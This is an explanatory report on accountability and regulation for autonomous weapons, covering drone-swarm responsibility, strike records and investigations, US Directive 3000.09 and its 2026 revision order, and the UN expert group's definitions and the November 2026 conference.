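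*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. Sparrow's argument faces a dilemma. If a machine truly makes its own decisions, it seems odd to say that it isn't responsible for them. If it doesn't, the decisions are those of the people who built and deployed it. Sparrow offers child soldiers as an example of a middle ground, where someone has enough autonomy to make decisions but not enough to be held responsible for them, but current recognition software has far less autonomy than a child.

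A more practical reply is that people who deploy a weapon remain answerable for what they did control. The commander in the lorry case couldn't control the track swap but did control the warning. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders put such choices in writing by issuing an advance control directive before a machine goes out of contact. The directive governs the machine's behaviour for a specified period when nobody can intervene. One example is a set of rules for robots sent into tunnels to rescue miners. A directive for the three drones might have forbidden them to attack a vehicle that had gone out of sight since it was last identified. If the commander had left out that rule, the directive would still show investigators what the commander had and hadn't considered.

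### Four sources of difficulty

Vincent Boulanin's work at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, with Bo and Bruun, gives four reasons why it is hard to trace violations involving autonomous weapons back to people. All four appear in the lorry case:

- **Unsettled law.** States don't agree on how much checking the law requires of a person who relies on such a system, so it is unclear whether 40 seconds was too short.
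- **Unpredictable behaviour.** It revives old disputes about accidents and risk-taking. The manual made a track swap foreseeable in general, but nobody could have predicted this one.
- **Many people.** Engineers, the ally, the commander, the officer and three crews all contributed, and each could reasonably assume that the others had done their part.
- **Investigation.** Opaque software can hide the cause, although digital logs may also make it easier to find.

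Oktenli's article for the Lieber Institute lists the difficulty of foreseeing what a system will do as the last of these reasons. The original study includes it in the second reason. The distinction matters because armies can improve their investigations even if the software's behaviour stays hard to predict.

The American strike on the school in Minab shows how responsibility can be spread across many people. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, describes a "targeting error", which leaves open whose error it was and whether it was unlawful. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. The headline gives only AI as the cause, but the text adds staffing cuts to the old data and overreliance on AI described in other accounts. Different offices were presumably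 responsible for the data, the staffing and the use of AI, so each could blame the others.

Boulanin and Bo (2023), in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, want states to draw up a scheme of responsibility that sets out who should do what, when and where. In the case of the lorry, such a scheme might make the commander responsible for the display settings, the officer for obtaining a recent picture and each crew for a last look before impact. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 places accountability at every level of command. Without such a division of duties, that could leave everyone responsible in general but no one specifically responsible for obtaining a recent picture.

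### Where the composition rule leaves the human decision

The three drones could have used any of Oktenli's three composition rules to reach their joint decision, and investigators would have a different person to question under each one.

The first requires every member's own targeting threshold to be met before the group attacks. Oktenli considers this the easiest to trace and says that small Ukrainian drone teams worked in roughly this way early in the war, with explicit human confirmations. If three operators each looked at the lorry and pressed "yes", investigators can ask all three what they saw. But a threshold can also be a number in software. If each drone needed a score of 0.90 and the three scored 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92, the log contains three confirmations even though no person made a decision. The confirmations also aren't independent, because the drones were running the same model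 and following the same track.

Under the second rule, the operation succeeds if enough of the group reach their targets. Suppose an army sends 12 drones after four launchers and counts destroying three as a success. Nine drones destroy three launchers, and the other three drones hit the lorry. The operation has met its goal, and a report that measures only the goal won't mention the lorry. The human decision was made during planning, when someone chose the area, the number of drones and the acceptable losses. Oktenli warns that responsibility then spreads across the whole group and that no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. Investigators would have to reconstruct what all 12 did.

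Under the third rule, one drone leads and the others follow. If the leader mistook the logs for rocket tubes, the two followers attacked without using their own recognition software. Responsibility is easy to assign in principle, because one person set the leader's limits or approved its target. Oktenli asks whether that person understood what the followers would do once committed. In the lorry case, the followers belonged to other units, whose commanders had in effect let someone they didn't know choose their drones' target.

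Responsibility also depends on whether the lorry suffered one attack or three. The Australian Army Research Centre says planners need to know whether a swarm is one agent made of several systems or several agents with their own goals. If it was one attack, a single check of the target might have been enough. If it was three, each crew had its own duty to verify the target, and the other crews' attacks do not excuse a failure to do so.

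### What a useful record contains

Investigators can reconstruct the decision only from what the system recorded, whichever rule the drones followed. The table lists what a useful record would include and what investigators might learn from it about the lorry.

| Entry | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | The last clear sighting was 25 minutes old, and the officer never saw the picture |
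| Model and software versions | All three drones ran the same recognition model |
| Scores over time | The label changed to "lorry" for a few seconds in the forest and then changed back |
| Settings | The commander had switched off the warning about old sightings |
| Approvals | Who approved the attack, and what was on the screen at that moment |
| Timing | The officer spent 40 seconds on the track while a drone with a working link was in range |
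| Later changes | Someone relabelled the track "civilian" an hour after the strike |

Oktenli wants records to show whether the system's classification changed back and forth before settling. A final score of 0.95 looks reliable, but a record that the label was still changing ten minutes earlier would show an investigator where to look, and might have given the officer reason to wait.

Shared maps are always being corrected, and each correction should be a new entry that leaves the old one readable. If the new label overwrote the old one, investigators might conclude that the officer had seen the word "civilian" and approved the attack anyway. That would move the officer from the bottom row of the table of intent to the top.

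Boulanin and Bo point out that even programmers can't fully explain how current recognition software learns to identify a type of target, and they suggest that states could rule out designs that prevent anyone from tracing the cause of an incident. Having the exact model version helps with this problem, because investigators who also have the original images can run the software again. They could cover the logs in the picture and see whether the score drops. This could show what triggered the mistake, though not how the model learned it. If the army has replaced the model and kept no copy, investigators can't run the test.

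*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of each autonomous system and the state of its model. Each entry would name the defence force as the responsible legal person, and the weapons review would be tied to the registered version. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies in the mountains under a mission plan written as enforceable rules. If it loses contact, its authority lapses at limits set in the plan. Investigators could use the register to find out which software was flying and who is legally responsible for it, but an entry naming the whole defence force wouldn't help them choose between the officer and the commander.

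### A tamper-proof record of false inputs

Engineers can make a record very hard to alter without leaving traces. In one common method, each entry carries a short code calculated from its own contents and the code of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes that follow. As long as someone outside the army's control keeps a copy of the latest code, nobody can change earlier entries undetected.

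This protects the record only from the moment it is written. In the lorry case, it would prove that the track was labelled "rocket launcher" with a probability of 97% when the officer approved the attack, but not that there was a launcher. If the officer had ticked "recent image checked" without checking one, the record would preserve the false statement. If an enemy had slowly corrupted the shared data, the log would still look intact.

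To check the inputs, investigators need evidence that never passed through the system, such as the wreck, the sawmill's delivery notes or the location history of the driver's phone. They also need both the original images and the conclusions drawn from them, so that someone can re-examine the images instead of relying on the stored labels.

### What stands in the way of an investigation

States have a legal duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but Bo and colleagues found no universal guidelines on how to do it. The kind of inquiry a state opens affects what gets examined. A safety investigation looks for technical faults, an administrative one establishes the facts and may find wider problems, and a criminal one looks for a guilty person. If the army treats the strike on the lorry as a software fault, investigators may never examine the commander's settings.

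Critics also complain that armies treat each incident as a separate event. In the lorry case, each of the three units might review its own drone and correctly find that it hit the track it had been given. All three units would miss the cause, which was in the tracking software and at headquarters.

Secrecy limits what outside investigators can learn. They generally depend on what the state is willing to share, unless they act under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The inquiry into the Minab strike, for example, began in March 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and its findings were still unpublished eight months later. An army has good reasons to hide how its sensors work, but weaker ones to hide how old a record was or whether someone dismissed a warning. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails*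 that the law requires taking the strike seriously to learn from it and prevent the next failure, which is hard if the lessons stay classified.

The drones are usually gone, along with any data they didn't transmit. If each drone sent a 200-byte summary of its position, software version, score and chosen target every second for its last two minutes, the total would be 24 kilobytes per drone, less than many single photographs, and another drone could store it. Heavy jamming might block even these small transmissions. Bo and colleagues mention the data recorders proposed for self-driving vehicles, but a recorder sturdy enough to survive an explosion adds weight to a small drone, and the enemy may find it first.

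Allied data raise a different problem. In the lorry case, only the ally had a clear picture of the launcher. The ally may refuse to release it because doing so would reveal how good its cameras are, or may have deleted it under its own rules. Oktenli, in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, wants allies to settle beforehand how they will communicate and review attacks by autonomous systems. Such agreements seem to be at an early stage. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* still lists the friction between automated networks and coalition partners' differing legal rules as a subject for research.

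Finally, a company may own the software and employ the only people who understand it. It has a commercial interest in protecting its code and a legal interest in showing that the fault lay in the data or with the users. Government ownership, which CSIS favours partly so that a chief executive's decisions can't affect operations, would also give military investigators direct access to the code and logs. But the institution under investigation would then control all the evidence. A contract could secure much of the same access by requiring the company to keep every version it has delivered, with its test results, and to open them to an independent investigator after a strike like the one on the lorry.

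## National and international rules

The rules each government sets for its own forces partly determine whether anyone has to approve a strike and what testers and lawyers must examine beforehand. The main American rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although governments have discussed the subject at the United Nations for more than a decade.

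### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. According to Just Security, the phrase has no agreed definition and doesn't mean constant control of the weapon. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

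The flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew can't review each incoming missile, while an officer considering a strike on a rocket launcher beside a farmhouse may have time to look at a recent image. But the standard is so vague that an officer who spends three minutes on each target and one who spends 20 seconds could both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. If a weapon can't finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request new instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft loses contact, it may continue towards a target that an operator has already selected, but it must not select a new one. A drone that lost its link on the way to the launcher could therefore still attack it, but couldn't switch to a second launcher it passed.

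Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first decision and its acquisition chief for the second. They consider, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgment, how testers have examined the weapon and whether lawyers have reviewed it. The directive exempts four groups of systems from this senior review:

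- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that protect crewed bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or mass attacks by hitting objects such as missiles
- supervised systems that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, though not the legal review.

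Because of how the first exemption is worded, a drone like Anduril's Altius needs senior review if it has a built-in mode that works without an operator's final decision, even if every unit leaves that mode switched off.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that American forces are not currently authorised to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. It knows of no reports to the contrary, but says the Pentagon has never confirmed this directly. Since the directive contains a procedure for approving such weapons, officials could authorise them without changing the rules. Projects that might lead to one include Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

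### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one internally, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 version.

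According to CSIS, NSPM-11 treats AI as a "technology stack" of several layers and requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct their results. While a group of drones is out of radio contact, people can do neither, so the only controls are the ones they set before launch, such as a boundary or an approval that expires.

### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

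CSIS thinks the revision will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system. It argues that people still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the choice of target is moving into the software that directs these weapons. CSIS would keep the directive's test but apply it to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or is software commanding one. CSIS also offers a looser version that would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or destruction.

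Counting the software as a weapon would put it through the same senior review as an autonomous drone, but CSIS still wants American forces to start experimenting with autonomy in exercises now, because Russia is already learning from combat. CSIS also wants developers to analyse every mission to find out where the software fails.

Just Security recommends keeping the existing categories but tightening them. It first recommends that the Pentagon explain how closely connected the members of a "specific target group" must be. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that a drone spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of more than 300 square kilometres.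 The drones would be searching farms and roads that nobody had considered when the commander approved an attack on a formation in one place.

Just Security also calls for terms to describe what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps. It acknowledges that autonomy may in future lie more in a network of platforms than in any single weapon. This brings its proposal closer to that of CSIS, but only CSIS offers a definition that covers the network.

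Suppose a program at headquarters selects a rocket launcher from the shared battlefield picture and sends its coordinates to a drone without anyone approving the target. The drone, which has no recognition software, flies to the coordinates and explodes.

Taken separately, neither the drone nor the program looks like an autonomous weapon under the 2023 directive, because the drone doesn't select targets and the program carries no explosives. The drone doesn't fit the semi-autonomous category either, because no operator selected its target. The US military's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need, so officials could treat the program and the drone as one system, which would then be autonomous. That is the most sensible reading, but the directive doesn't explain how much of a network counts as part of a weapon, and a program office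 in a hurry has a strong incentive to choose a narrower reading.

Under CSIS's main definition, the program itself is an autonomous weapon system because it selects the launcher and uses the drone to attack it. But the definition might cover neither program if engineers divide the job between one that picks targets and another that assigns drones. The looser version would cover both, along with software that translates intercepted messages, because a mistranslation can lead to a kill. Senior officials who had to review every such program would have less time for the ones that choose targets.

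If an officer approved an attack on four launchers in an orchard and the launchers then drove off in different directions, a strict definition of the target group would require the drones to request approval again. Stricter definitions would not limit the headquarters program, because no officer defined a target group for it.

Neither proposal deals with approvals given without a careful check. Under the American categories, a network is semi-autonomous if a person formally selects the targets, even if an officer only glances at each of the program's choices before accepting it.

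### Autonomous Warfare Command and the Anthropic dispute

While the definitions remain unsettled, the Pentagon is expanding its drone forces. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, set up in late 2025, started with a budget of $225 million. The request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, 240 times as much. In April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress to expect a subordinate command for autonomous warfare. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that by 30 September the plan was for a full combatant command, the military's twelfth.

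A team called Project Agincourt is setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027, under a one-page memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass a law.

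The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission statement doesn't mention human judgment or civilian harm, though the directive and the law of war would still apply. A single headquarters could make oversight easier, for example by keeping one record of software versions across the services. The officials who carry out the senior reviews work outside the headquarters, which matters because its success will depend on fielding drones fast.

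Suppliers can also set limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, one of the restrictions that led to the company's supply-chain risk label. This restriction went further than Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons after senior review. The Pentagon didn't want a company to decide which lawful uses were open to it. For Anthropic, relying on the directive alone would have meant accepting a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

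Courts have so far disagreed about the label. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld it by two votes to one in September, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a California court had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web (2026). The dispute is about how the government may treat a supplier, so it won't settle how much human control a weapon needs.

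### How the UN definition changed

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, working from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly.

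The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify a target, select it and attack it without a human operator intervening. A system still fits this description if an operator only sets the parameters of the targets. A drone ordered to attack any rocket launcher in a valley would therefore count as autonomous.

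In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that "functionally integrated" suggested that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not belong, because the battery can fire without it.

The headquarters program in the earlier example would fall within the definition because the drone can't find anything by itself. If engineers gave the drone its own recognition software, however, it could attack without the program. The program might then fall outside the definition, even if it still chose most of the targets. Improving the drone could therefore reduce how much software the rules cover.

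On 4 September 2026 the group adopted new wording. It applies the term to one or more weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify a target, select it and attack it, with loss of life, without their operator intervening. In den Bosch said the new wording meant the same as the old but avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

Sari doubts that, because parts can operate together much more loosely than "functional integration" implies. In a network, the camera that finds the launcher, the computer that confirms the sighting and the drone that strikes may all change from one day to the next. With ten cameras, three programs and 20 drones, there are 600 ways to combine one of each, so nobody can draw up a fixed list of the system's parts. The words "capable of" may widen the definition further by including sensors merely because they might contribute to an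 attack.

If a platform like Maven, with its 179 data sources, could also order strikes without a person, then under a literal reading every source might count as part of an autonomous weapon. Countries party to Additional Protocol I might then have to include ordinary sensors in a weapons review. Sari says this breadth isn't necessarily a flaw, but that it is unclear whether governments intended it.

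The looser wording matches how these networks operate, and developers can't avoid it by splitting one program into two. But it doesn't make clear where a review should stop. Since nobody can examine every possible combination, a practical review would have to set conditions that apply to all of them, such as which data feeds may trigger an attack and how old a sighting may be.

### What counts as a human decision

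Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch said he understood the new definition to depend on what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a network in which an officer approves every target could still count as autonomous if a setting would let it attack without approval.

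In den Bosch also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a formation they have identified. If people choose only a category, and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system is still autonomous. For example, an officer who approves an attack on four known launchers in an orchard has selected a group, but one who approves an attack on any launcher in the valley has selected only a category. This is close to the American distinction, and it leaves the same doubt about tanks that scatter after approval.

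The UN definition still seems to exclude software that only advises people. SIPRI reached that conclusion about an earlier draft, citing Israel's reported use of AI to inform targeting in Gaza as an example. On that reading, the new elements would cover a single drone that chose its own target but not a program that proposed thousands of targets for rapid approval.

The table applies the definitions to four arrangements, using CSIS's main version.

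| Arrangement | 2023 directive | CSIS proposal | UN draft, December 2025 | UN text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each target, and the software can't attack without approval | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| An officer approves each target, but a setting can remove that step | Needs senior review because it has an autonomous mode | Autonomous | Probably autonomous | Autonomous |
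| An officer approves any launcher in the valley for 30 minutes | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| A program selects, a drone strikes and nobody approves | Autonomous if officials treat both as one system | Autonomous if one program selects and directs the attack | Autonomous if the drone needs the program | Autonomous |

### What the UN elements would require

A system that meets the UN definition isn't automatically forbidden. The elements adopted in September restate the law of war. They also call for control and human judgement, for measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, and for people to remain accountable.

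Under the December draft, states would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system can make by itself. The system couldn't significantly change these limits without a person's involvement. Drones in a swarm could presumably still use an auction to decide which of them attacks which launcher, but they couldn't add trucks to the list of targets.

States would also ensure that people could deactivate a system in time "and/or" that it could deactivate or destroy itself. Because of the "and/or", a stop button alone would satisfy the wording, even though its signal can't reach a drone behind a hill. An approval that expires would still work when the link fails, because it needs no signal.

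The final text omits two restrictions from the December draft, which would have limited autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The limit to military objects was missing from the draft report of July 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for its return in August. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

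This rule would suit recognition software, which identifies what an object is more reliably than how it is being used. It would still need exceptions for military ambulances and for crews trying to surrender. A person would have to approve any strike on an object that is a lawful target only because of how it is being used, such as a pickup carrying ammunition.

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police might use them or armed groups might acquire them. The adopted text contains no such ban. Even so, the ICRC regarded the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

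The other provision, which In den Bosch removed on 3 September, told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of weapons being passed on to others.

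States that accepted the remaining words still disagreed about their effect. Türkiye said it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations. In its view, "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and control and human judgement are not new legal standards. Türkiye also opposes using the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the group's report doesn't reflect all the progress made but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations. More than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

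### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, records Austria's warning that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Austria also said that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not resolve the remaining disputes.

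Russia told the same meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and in November it raised procedural objections. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

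Russia is right that the law of war applies whatever the technology, and attacking civilians is as unlawful with an autonomous drone as with a rifle. But existing law does not settle how much checking a person who relies on software must do, and if each state decides for itself, states will continue to disagree. Autonomous weapons might reduce harm in some uses, such as intercepting other drones, but no government has published error rates that would support that claim for attacks on people and vehicles.

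One practical argument against a treaty is that rules based on particular technical terms can become outdated, as the trouble over "functionally integrated" suggests, while voluntary norms are easier to update. But voluntary norms are also easier to ignore in a war, when the pressure to remove human approval is greatest. Compliance with a treaty would be hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from the outside of a drone whether a person has to approve its targets.

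The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) carries the Associated Press account of the reactions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might focus on its shortcomings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

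"Elaborate" commits the group to drafting something, which goes further than collecting elements. But the consensus rule still applies, so the United States or Russia can block a binding protocol in 2028 as they blocked a mandate to negotiate one in 2026. Supporters could instead write a separate treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive, so a separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without several of the countries doing the most to develop them.

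China's position is less clear. At the preparatory meeting, it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say whether the rules should be binding.

### American and Chinese statements on human control

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included that agreement in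 a written statement after the talks.

The wording could allow very different systems. A person could be "involved" by approving each target, by supervising a swarm and being able to stop it, or by setting an area and a time limit before launch. If Bessent meant that a person must take part in every decision to attack, the agreement would be stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows weapons to select and engage targets without a person taking part in the decision, and the Pentagon would have to change the directive to comply. If setting the area and time limit in advance is enough, neither country would have to give up autonomous weapons.
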